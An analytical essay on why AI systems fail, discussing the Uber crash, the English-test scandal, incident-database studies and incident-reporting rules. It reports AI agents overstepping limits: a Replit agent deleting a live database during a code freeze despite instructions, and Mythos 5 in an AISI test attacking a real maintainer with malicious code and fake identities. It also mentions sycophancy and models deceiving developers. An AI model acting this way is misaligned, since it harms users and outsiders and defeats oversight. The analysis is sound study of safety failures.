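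The study explains how an organisation can produce bad data without anybody choosing to. A label guessed by a hurried worker looks the same in a spreadsheet as one checked by a specialist, and the model's developer may never meet either person. The 92% comes from the memories of 53 people, and a cascade could mean a delay or an abandoned project as well as harm to the public, so the figure is not a failure rate. The researchers also had no comparison group of projects where data work was well rewarded, so the study supports their account of incentives but doesn't measure how much improving them would help.

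### Macrae's five domains

To classify such weaknesses more fully, Macrae analysed 48 documents about Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, including official reports, company reviews and investigative journalism. The resulting framework has five domains of risk.

| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Connections that let a fault in one part spread to others | New software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests |
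| Organisational | Weak supervision, expertise or oversight | The company had no safety management system and no dedicated safety manager for its test driving |
| Technological | Limits of the machine and its controls | Cars reportedly needed a human to intervene every one to three miles |
| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | Serious near misses, including a car driving on the pavement, reportedly went unreviewed for days |
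| Cultural | Shared beliefs, values and habits | Managers reportedly concentrated on the number of miles the cars drove themselves |

The domains affected one another. Uber used miles driven as a proxy for progress, and later acknowledged that this could create "perverse incentives". According to press reports that Macrae cites, the pursuit of miles contributed to the decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. In November 2017 the company reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days it restricted emergency braking, which passengers found uncomfortable. Flawed objectives can therefore occur in management targets as well as in software.

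Macrae calls the framework provisional because it is based on one crash. Other companies may have had the same pressures and habits without killing anybody, and studying one crash cannot show how many did. The domains also overlap. Uber's one-second braking delay appears under both structural and technological risk, so counting the failures in each domain would mean little. The framework is more useful as a list of places to look for risks. Much of the evidence about culture comes from current and former employees who spoke to journalists, and it is weaker than the evidence from the car's data.

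### Human review and the English-test scandal

Companies often respond to worries about a system's mistakes by promising that a person will check its output. The UK's English-test scandal is a large-scale example of what such human checks can and can't do. In February 2014 the BBC broadcast secret filming of organised cheating in English tests that foreign students took for their visas. The testing company ETS then used voice recognition to look for the same voice speaking under different names, and flagged 97% of the tests.

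The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, reported in *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) that ETS had identified 97% of about 58,000 tests taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014 as suspicious. After people had listened to the recordings, ETS classed 58% of all the tests as "invalid", meaning it believed someone other than the candidate had taken them, and 39% as "questionable". The Home Office cancelled visas based on the invalid results.

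#### What the reviewers contributed

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors among volunteers monitoring a simulated flight. Those with a mostly reliable computer aid did worse than those without one, and some followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

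The software flagged 97% of tests, and the listeners at ETS confirmed about three-fifths of those, or 58% of all tests. They were therefore not simply approving its output. But the software flagged so many tests that it did almost nothing to separate cheats from honest candidates, which left nearly all the sorting to the listeners. The reliability of that sorting depends on how often they mistook two different people for the same person, which cannot be worked out from the 58%. That figure could result from widespread cheating judged by careful listeners, or from less cheating judged by listeners whom the software had primed to expect a match.

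ETS could have measured the effect by mixing in pairs of recordings that it knew came from different people, without telling the listeners which they were. If the listeners had called 10% of those pairs a match, the Home Office would have had a rough idea of the risk to innocent students.

#### What the auditors could establish

The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had been widespread, but that the Home Office had acted vigorously against suspected cheats without trying equally hard to protect people who had not cheated. It could not establish how many people had been wrongly accused. An expert the Home Office later hired estimated that fewer than 1% of the "invalid" results were wrong, but relied on ETS's own account of its methods. With about 34,000 invalid results, an error rate of 1% would mean 340 wrong accusations, and 10% would mean 3,400.

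Appeals did not settle the matter either. The auditors reported that people had won about 3,600 of 12,500 appeals. Judges could also allow appeals on grounds such as family life, so the figures did not show how many people had won because they had not cheated. Many of the accused could at first appeal only after leaving the country, which made it harder to give evidence. A working appeal system would have helped individuals and shown the Home Office how often ETS was wrong.

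Automation bias plausibly contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. There is much stronger evidence that the Home Office failed to check the method before cancelling visas.

### Replit and excessive access

Human review comes too late if a system can do irreversible damage in a second. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, records that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

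The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. The customer's protection therefore depended on the model following that instruction every time. This model did not, though a better one might have. If the agent's login had allowed it only to read the live database, the same delete command would have produced an error message.

Engineers have long given programs no more access than they need and kept experimental work away from live data, so these safeguards were available and well known before Replit's failure. After the deletion, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. A company might leave such safeguards out because an agent that has to ask before every change is slower and less impressive, but Replit could have required permission only for actions that are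 hard to undo.

Kumar and colleagues regard such events as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with its logins, tools and authority. They also found a gap in how researchers look for hazards. Every case in InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 security tests for agents, includes an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted. In the registry, 92 records are safety failures that no attacker triggered.

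### AISI's test of July 2026

The UK's AISI tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. It gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

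AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs. The nine runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

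#### The set-up

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. Nobody had built a system to monitor the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

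The set-up passes the counterfactual test, because an agent without internet access could not have reached the maintainer. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is almost exactly Leveson's position.

#### The model

The set-up does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than other models under the same conditions. The mistaken instructions do not fully explain it either, because the model also went out of bounds in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

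In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI examined the model's part. When an agent works for a long time, its software periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

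When the researchers added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 samples. As with Replit, a written prohibition made the behaviour rarer but did not eliminate it.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in at most 8%, including two that never did. Since every model faced the same scenarios, the differences must come largely from the models. However, GPT-6 Astra usually described its surroundings as fake, which makes its figure hard to interpret.

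Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and that this biased its reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call their evidence about training indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they were also more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real work.

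#### Weighing the two

The test environment and the model's learned behaviour both caused the attack on the maintainer, but the experiments do not show how much each contributed. Changing either would probably have prevented the attack. Cutting off internet access would almost certainly have done so, whereas choosing a different model would only have made an attack less likely. This is a good reason to fix the test environment first, but the model's behaviour is still a problem because other organisations will give similar models internet access for ordinary work.

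The two also differ in how foreseeable they were. AISI says it did not expect agents to target real people. It also says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic had three similar incidents, in which models reached real computer systems because of a mistake in another company's test environment. But it disclosed them on 30 July, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), too late to warn AISI.

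In 2025, AISI could have done a hazard analysis by asking what could happen if a skilled hacking agent, with its filters off and the internet open, left the exercise. That would have been enough to identify the hazard without predicting the fake identities, which were surprising.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow would doubt that such questions can always save an organisation. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully predict, which Perrow calls interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure quickly affects others, with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they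 are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare.

This challenges the premise that somebody could have foreseen the need for a different choice. If nobody could have imagined the combination of small faults that caused an accident, failing to foresee it was not negligence. Extra safeguards may not help either, because each adds parts that can interact. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. But if the safeguards share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 emergencies, all three fail together about once in 1,000. Designers who assumed independence would then have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 1,000, even if they were right about how often each safeguard fails.

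#### Two replies

Other researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews trained constantly and checked one another's work, and even the lowest-ranking person on deck could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. On this view, people can manage complexity and tight coupling if they look for small errors and have the authority to act on them, which test drivers lack when they cannot ground a fleet.

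Another reason Leveson disagrees with Perrow is that designers partly choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, so they can simplify it or add slack. She also rejects the idea that systems become dangerous unpredictably. In Dobbe's summary of her view, they tend to drift towards higher risk, often under pressure to cut costs, and an organisation can watch for signs of this drift. AISI's old judgement about internet access fits this description because it stayed in place as models became more capable, although cost was not the stated reason.

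#### The theories and the cases

Perrow's theory of normal accidents does not fit the English-test scandal well. A visa decision can wait while an expert examines the method, so the process had plenty of slack, and the main warning was a single implausible number. Replit's deletion was fast and damaging, but the interaction was simple, since an agent with permission to delete a database deleted it. Ordinary precautions would have been enough to prevent both failures.

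Uber's crash looks more like a normal accident, because the software's faults compounded one another in what Macrae describes as a cascade of failures. But Leveson's reply is convincing here, because nobody had to foresee the whole sequence to impose a simple constraint, such as leaving an independent braking system switched on.

AISI's incident partly supports both sides. Agents picked up accounts left by earlier agents even though the runs were supposed to be separate, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. However, open internet access connected the exercise to the outside world, and AISI could have restricted it. High-reliability research fits AISI's response better than its preparation. Staff stopped everything within an hour, and an alert maintainer rejected the code, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

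Perrow's argument is strongest for GPT-4o's flattery, because even with a better review, OpenAI might not have foreseen how its changes would combine. OpenAI could still have released the update to only 1% of users for the first few weeks, which would have limited the harm from whatever the review missed.

The high-reliability reply is harder to apply to AI because aircraft carrier crews learn from thousands of landings with equipment that changes slowly, whereas a developer may replace a model every few months with one that fails in new ways. Much of what its staff learned about the old model may then no longer apply. Access restrictions are less affected by such changes, because a login that cannot delete a database also protects it from next year's model, provided the new model cannot get round the restriction.

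## How often each cause appears in incident records

The failures discussed so far are mostly famous ones. They show that biased data, flawed objectives and weak design processes sometimes cause AI failures, but not how often. Testing the claim that many failures begin this way requires counts, and several researchers have counted causes across incident databases. Their counts support the claim only if the available evidence shows what caused each incident, and the recorded incidents must also resemble the unrecorded ones for the counts to apply to AI failures in general.

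"Many" is weaker than "most". A few hundred well-established cases would justify it, even if they were a small share of all failures.

### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted incidents from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied in depth.

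| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's wishes | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack | Somebody compromises the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | An Arkansas program that cut disabled people's care hours |
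| Failure of human oversight | A person fails to correct the system | The UK's English-test scandal |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in an unsuitable setting | Starbucks software that gave staff erratic shifts |

CSET had not chosen its original incidents at random, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms on a random sample of 200. AI failure was by far the most common, with 89 incidents. The counts for all six mechanisms add up to more than 200 because one incident can involve several. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse.

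The 89 incidents are 44.5% of the sample, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. In a database of about 1,200 incidents, that suggests between 450 and 620 AI failures. This estimate doesn't measure how many of them were caused by the training data.

Hoffmann's category combines cases with different causes. It includes both COMPAS and the Arkansas program. The Arkansas program mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the scheme, which sounds more like a mistake in its rules than biased data, but both cases count equally toward the total. "Biased output" describes a symptom that can come from unrepresentative data, historical bias, a poor label or a badly chosen threshold.

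Some cases that might support the argument are also outside the 89. The Starbucks scheduling software matched shifts to predicted customer traffic and put cost savings ahead of predictable hours, which a critic could call a flawed objective. Hoffmann classes the case as integration harm because the software worked as intended. That is right if Starbucks wanted only to save money, in which case this isn't an AI failure, but the software did fail if the company wanted schedules that staff could manage.

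Hoffmann infers from the AI failures that developers' testing and risk management are either not effective enough or not used enough. That conclusion applies to any failure that gets past testing, including one no reasonable test would have caught, so it can't be used to count the failures that better testing would have prevented.

### The workplace study

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, report a much higher figure that is explicitly about design. They attribute 83% of workplace AI incidents to a mismatch between the traits a system showed and the traits workers wanted.

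The researchers started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from 2013 to November 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the incidents from news reports, and it identified 286 as having happened at work. They also asked 202 workers to describe the AI system they would want for tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. The researchers linked 214 of the incidents to at least one of these tasks and concluded that a mismatch had caused 179 of them.

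Those 179 incidents make up 83.6% of the matched incidents, but 63% of the workplace incidents and 14% of the incidents the researchers started with. The 83.6% figure therefore isn't an estimate for AI failures in general.

#### A counterfactual judged from news reports

The researchers also used GPT-5 to apply the counterfactual test. For each task in an incident, it judged from the news reports whether the system had shown one of the traits, such as being too imaginative. It then judged whether the incident would still have happened with a practical system. The researchers counted the mismatch as a cause if GPT-5 judged that the incident would not have happened and workers had wanted a practical system.

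A South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius AI, which invented court cases that ended up in an urgent filing. A practical system would not have invented them, so the mismatch passes the test. But calling the tool "too imaginative" nearly restates the failure and doesn't explain why it happened. The reason could be gaps in the training data, an objective that rewarded guessing, or the lack of an automatic check against a database of real judgments.

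In 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". This was the most common mismatch, but it explains even less, because nearly every wrong answer is imprecise, and a precise answer would usually have prevented an incident that began with a wrong one.

An incident also counted if any one of the 12 pairs was mismatched. If GPT-5 wrongly marked each pair as a cause 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would mark at least one pair in 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% of incidents with a single task, even if traits had caused none of them.

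Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's answers for 100 incidents and largely agreed with them. Their agreement score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good evidence that people and the model interpret the articles in the same way, but weak evidence that the interpretation is correct, because nobody had the systems' logs or could rerun the systems, and the researchers saw GPT-5's answers before judging them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that their method cannot establish causes as a controlled experiment would, and that other factors may have contributed.

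#### What developers said they wanted

The study also attributes 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, although its own counts, 293 out of 378, come to 78%. Both figures depend on a survey of 197 developers in the United States, who rated the same tasks as the workers. The study treated a mismatch as designed by developers if the surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers did not want.

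Nothing connects the surveyed developers to the systems that failed. Amazon's software for managing Flex delivery drivers, for example, dismissed people based largely on punctuality, with little human review. In the survey, developers valued speed more than human resources workers did, and the workers wanted explanations. The survey doesn't show what Amazon's engineers preferred, whether managers overruled them, or whether the software turned out as they intended. A better source is a press report about Amazon itself, in which an engineer said that the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage".

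The method can also fail to attribute an incident to developers who were at fault. Uber's engineers would presumably have agreed with everyone else that a self-driving car should be precise about pedestrians. Under the study's rule, the Tempe crash would therefore not be attributed to them, although they wrote the software that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

### Labelling technical causes

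The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme is a more direct attempt to record why systems fail. Pittaras and McGregor had experts apply it to 41 incidents.

An expert first identifies the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which is nearly always clear from news reports. The expert then infers what technology the system probably used from earlier incidents with the same goal, and identifies likely causes from incidents with the same technology. These causes include "distributional bias" and "concept drift", in which the patterns a model has learned go out of date. The expert links each label to a passage in the reports, explains the reasoning, and marks the label "known" if nearly certain or "potential" if only fairly confident.

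Experts marked which labels were known and which were guesses, so readers can set aside the guesses, which they cannot do with Hoffmann's counts. The average incident had 7.41 labels (1.20 for goals, 2.43 for technology and 3.78 for causes), of which about 3.61 were known and the rest were guesses. If every goal label was known, then only 2.41 of the other 6.21 labels were, or 39%.

Relying on earlier incidents to infer a new incident's cause is sensible when the evidence is thin, but it can make a popular explanation look more common than it is. If experts label the first five face recognition incidents "distributional bias", they are more likely to infer the same cause for the sixth. The sixth label then looks like further evidence, though it is partly based on the first five. The scheme also covers only technical causes, so it cannot record an ignored warning or a missing appeal process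 as a cause.

The 41 incidents were 12.4% of the roughly 330 in the database in November 2022, and the database has grown several times over since then. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the classification schemes that the database hosts covers all of its incidents. The CSET labels covered 214 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and they classify the harm rather than its technical cause.

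The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has separately used a language model to label every incident in the database. The labels record whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. MIT's *incident overview* places only 2% of incidents before deployment. This is consistent with the view that failures begin in development, because the labels record when the harm happened. For example, a false face match happens when police run a search, even if its cause lies in photographs that a company collected years earlier.

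### Whether newer systems fail differently

Many of the best-known examples of biased data involve older systems that score or classify people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how failures change as systems act more independently. It covers 695 incidents in which an agent failed in its dealings with people, selected from 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. The paper counts chatbots and image generators as agents, as well as systems that carry out long tasks alone.

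The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, which can overlap. In 453 incidents the user took part in each step (low autonomy), and in 242 the agent took the lead (high autonomy). The table shows six of the types.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Users cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
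| Nobody notices an error before it has an effect | 114 | 38 |
| Users cannot easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Users come to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

Agents went beyond what the user had delegated in about 38% of both high-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents. But people had no time to stop a visible failure in 22% of high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% of low-autonomy ones. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

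The contrast suggests that safeguards such as restricted access matter more when agents act on their own. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover published incidents and don't measure how often agents fail. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so differences in the products or in what journalists cover could explain part of the contrast.

Their study cannot show whether biased data has become a less common cause, because its 12 types describe what went wrong between a person and an agent, not what caused it. For example, when an Asian student asked the image tool Playground AI to make her portrait look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Skewed training pictures are a plausible cause, but the study classifies the incident as an agent exceeding its instructions. The researchers also excluded incidents that arose solely from a company's data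 practices or from disputes over training data.

Other counts suggest a shift away from technical faults. In MIT's *incident timeline*, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused intentionally rose. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 incidents and attributed most of them to how people used the systems.

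However, technical failures can make up a smaller share of incidents even as their number rises. If a database records 60 technical failures among 100 incidents one year and 90 among 300 a few years later, their share falls from 60% to 30%. Something like this may have happened, since systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, and many of those incidents are deliberate fakes. Misuse is not an AI failure, so researchers should exclude it before calculating what share of failures has a given cause.

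The causes seem to differ in engineers' own records. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents with documented root causes in systems that combine several AI components. Of these, 38 began in document retrieval, 31 in text generation, 29 in tool use and 28 in coordination between components. Typical faults included endless retries and a mismatch between users' questions and the stored documents, which is a form of distribution shift. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) draws on incidents in a service that runs AI models. It has categories for infrastructure, configuration, operations and the software that runs the models, but none for biased data.

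The collection of 150 incidents includes only those that visibly affected users or brought in an on-call engineer. A hiring model could mark down women without doing either, so the scarcity of such cases in engineers' records is poor evidence that biased data is rare.

### How publicity distorts the shares

Suppose 1,000 AI failures happen in a year and 200 of them involve biased data. Because discrimination makes a strong story, journalists report half of those 200 but only a tenth of the other 800. The database then contains 100 failures with biased data and 80 without. Biased data appears in 56% of the records but only 20% of the failures.

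The distortion depends on the ratio of the two reporting rates:

odds in the records = odds among all failures × (reporting rate with biased data ÷ reporting rate without it)

Here the odds among all failures are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. The odds in the records are therefore 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is a share of 56%. A researcher who knew the ratio could calculate the true share from the share in the records, but nobody knows the ratio for real incidents.

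Even a modest difference in how likely incidents are to be recorded matters more than the size of the sample. In Hoffmann's sample, 89 of 200 incidents (44.5%) involved AI failure. If such incidents are twice as likely as others to reach the database, their true share is about 29%. If they are half as likely, it is about 62%. Sampling error alone gives a range of only 38% to 51%. Labelling another thousand incidents would narrow that range but would not reduce the larger uncertainty from uneven recording.

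Hoffmann expects the database to over-represent incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate, and to under-represent integration harm. It is harder to guess whether incidents caused by biased data are over- or under-represented, because discrimination is newsworthy but often hard to detect from a single case.

A few prolific sources can also skew a collection of incident records. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted. The share rose to 40% when they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records. Many records came from security researchers who demonstrated a weakness before anyone had exploited it, so the 24% figure reflects who contributes to the registry more than how dangerous agents are.

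Publicity is what makes a failure well known, so it distorts the picture only when somebody generalises from well-known failures to AI failures as a whole.

### What mandatory reporting could add

Regulators could learn about incidents from companies, without relying on journalists. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days otherwise. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify.

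Companies can report only the failures they notice, though. Suppose that in the same invented year they detect and report 90% of the 800 other failures, because crashes and outages are hard to miss, but only 10% of the 200 involving biased data. Biased data would then make up 20 of 740 reports, or 2.7%. Its true share is 20%, so the law would have replaced a large overestimate with a large underestimate. To avoid this, regulators would also need to test for unequal error rates or have companies do so.

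The greater benefit may be better evidence about causes, though what companies disclose will depend on the questions. Sidhu and colleagues compare three proposed forms. Under the European Commission's draft, companies would report what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes to a final report. Under the OECD's version, they would report whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and could describe faults in the data, the model and the wider system separately. CSET asks for technical documentation, including datasheets that describe the training data. The OECD's questions come closest to separating biased training data, flawed objectives and weak design processes.

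For agents, Wang and colleagues would also record how independently the system was working, whether anyone had to approve its actions, and whether the result could be undone. The two main public databases do not record these details. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft EU code for general-purpose AI required companies to analyse root causes but that the EU had not yet explained how.

American rules are narrower. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. New York has adopted the same definition, which would not normally cover a biased hiring tool or a hospital risk score.

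Even if every failure were reported, regulators could not calculate a failure rate without knowing how many systems are in use and how often people use them. NASA has collected voluntary reports of aviation incidents for decades, and it warns that the data cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

An experiment would be the most useful addition to a final report on an individual incident. The developer could change one suspected cause, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced the hospital algorithm's label, then rerun the system on the same cases and report whether the failure went away.
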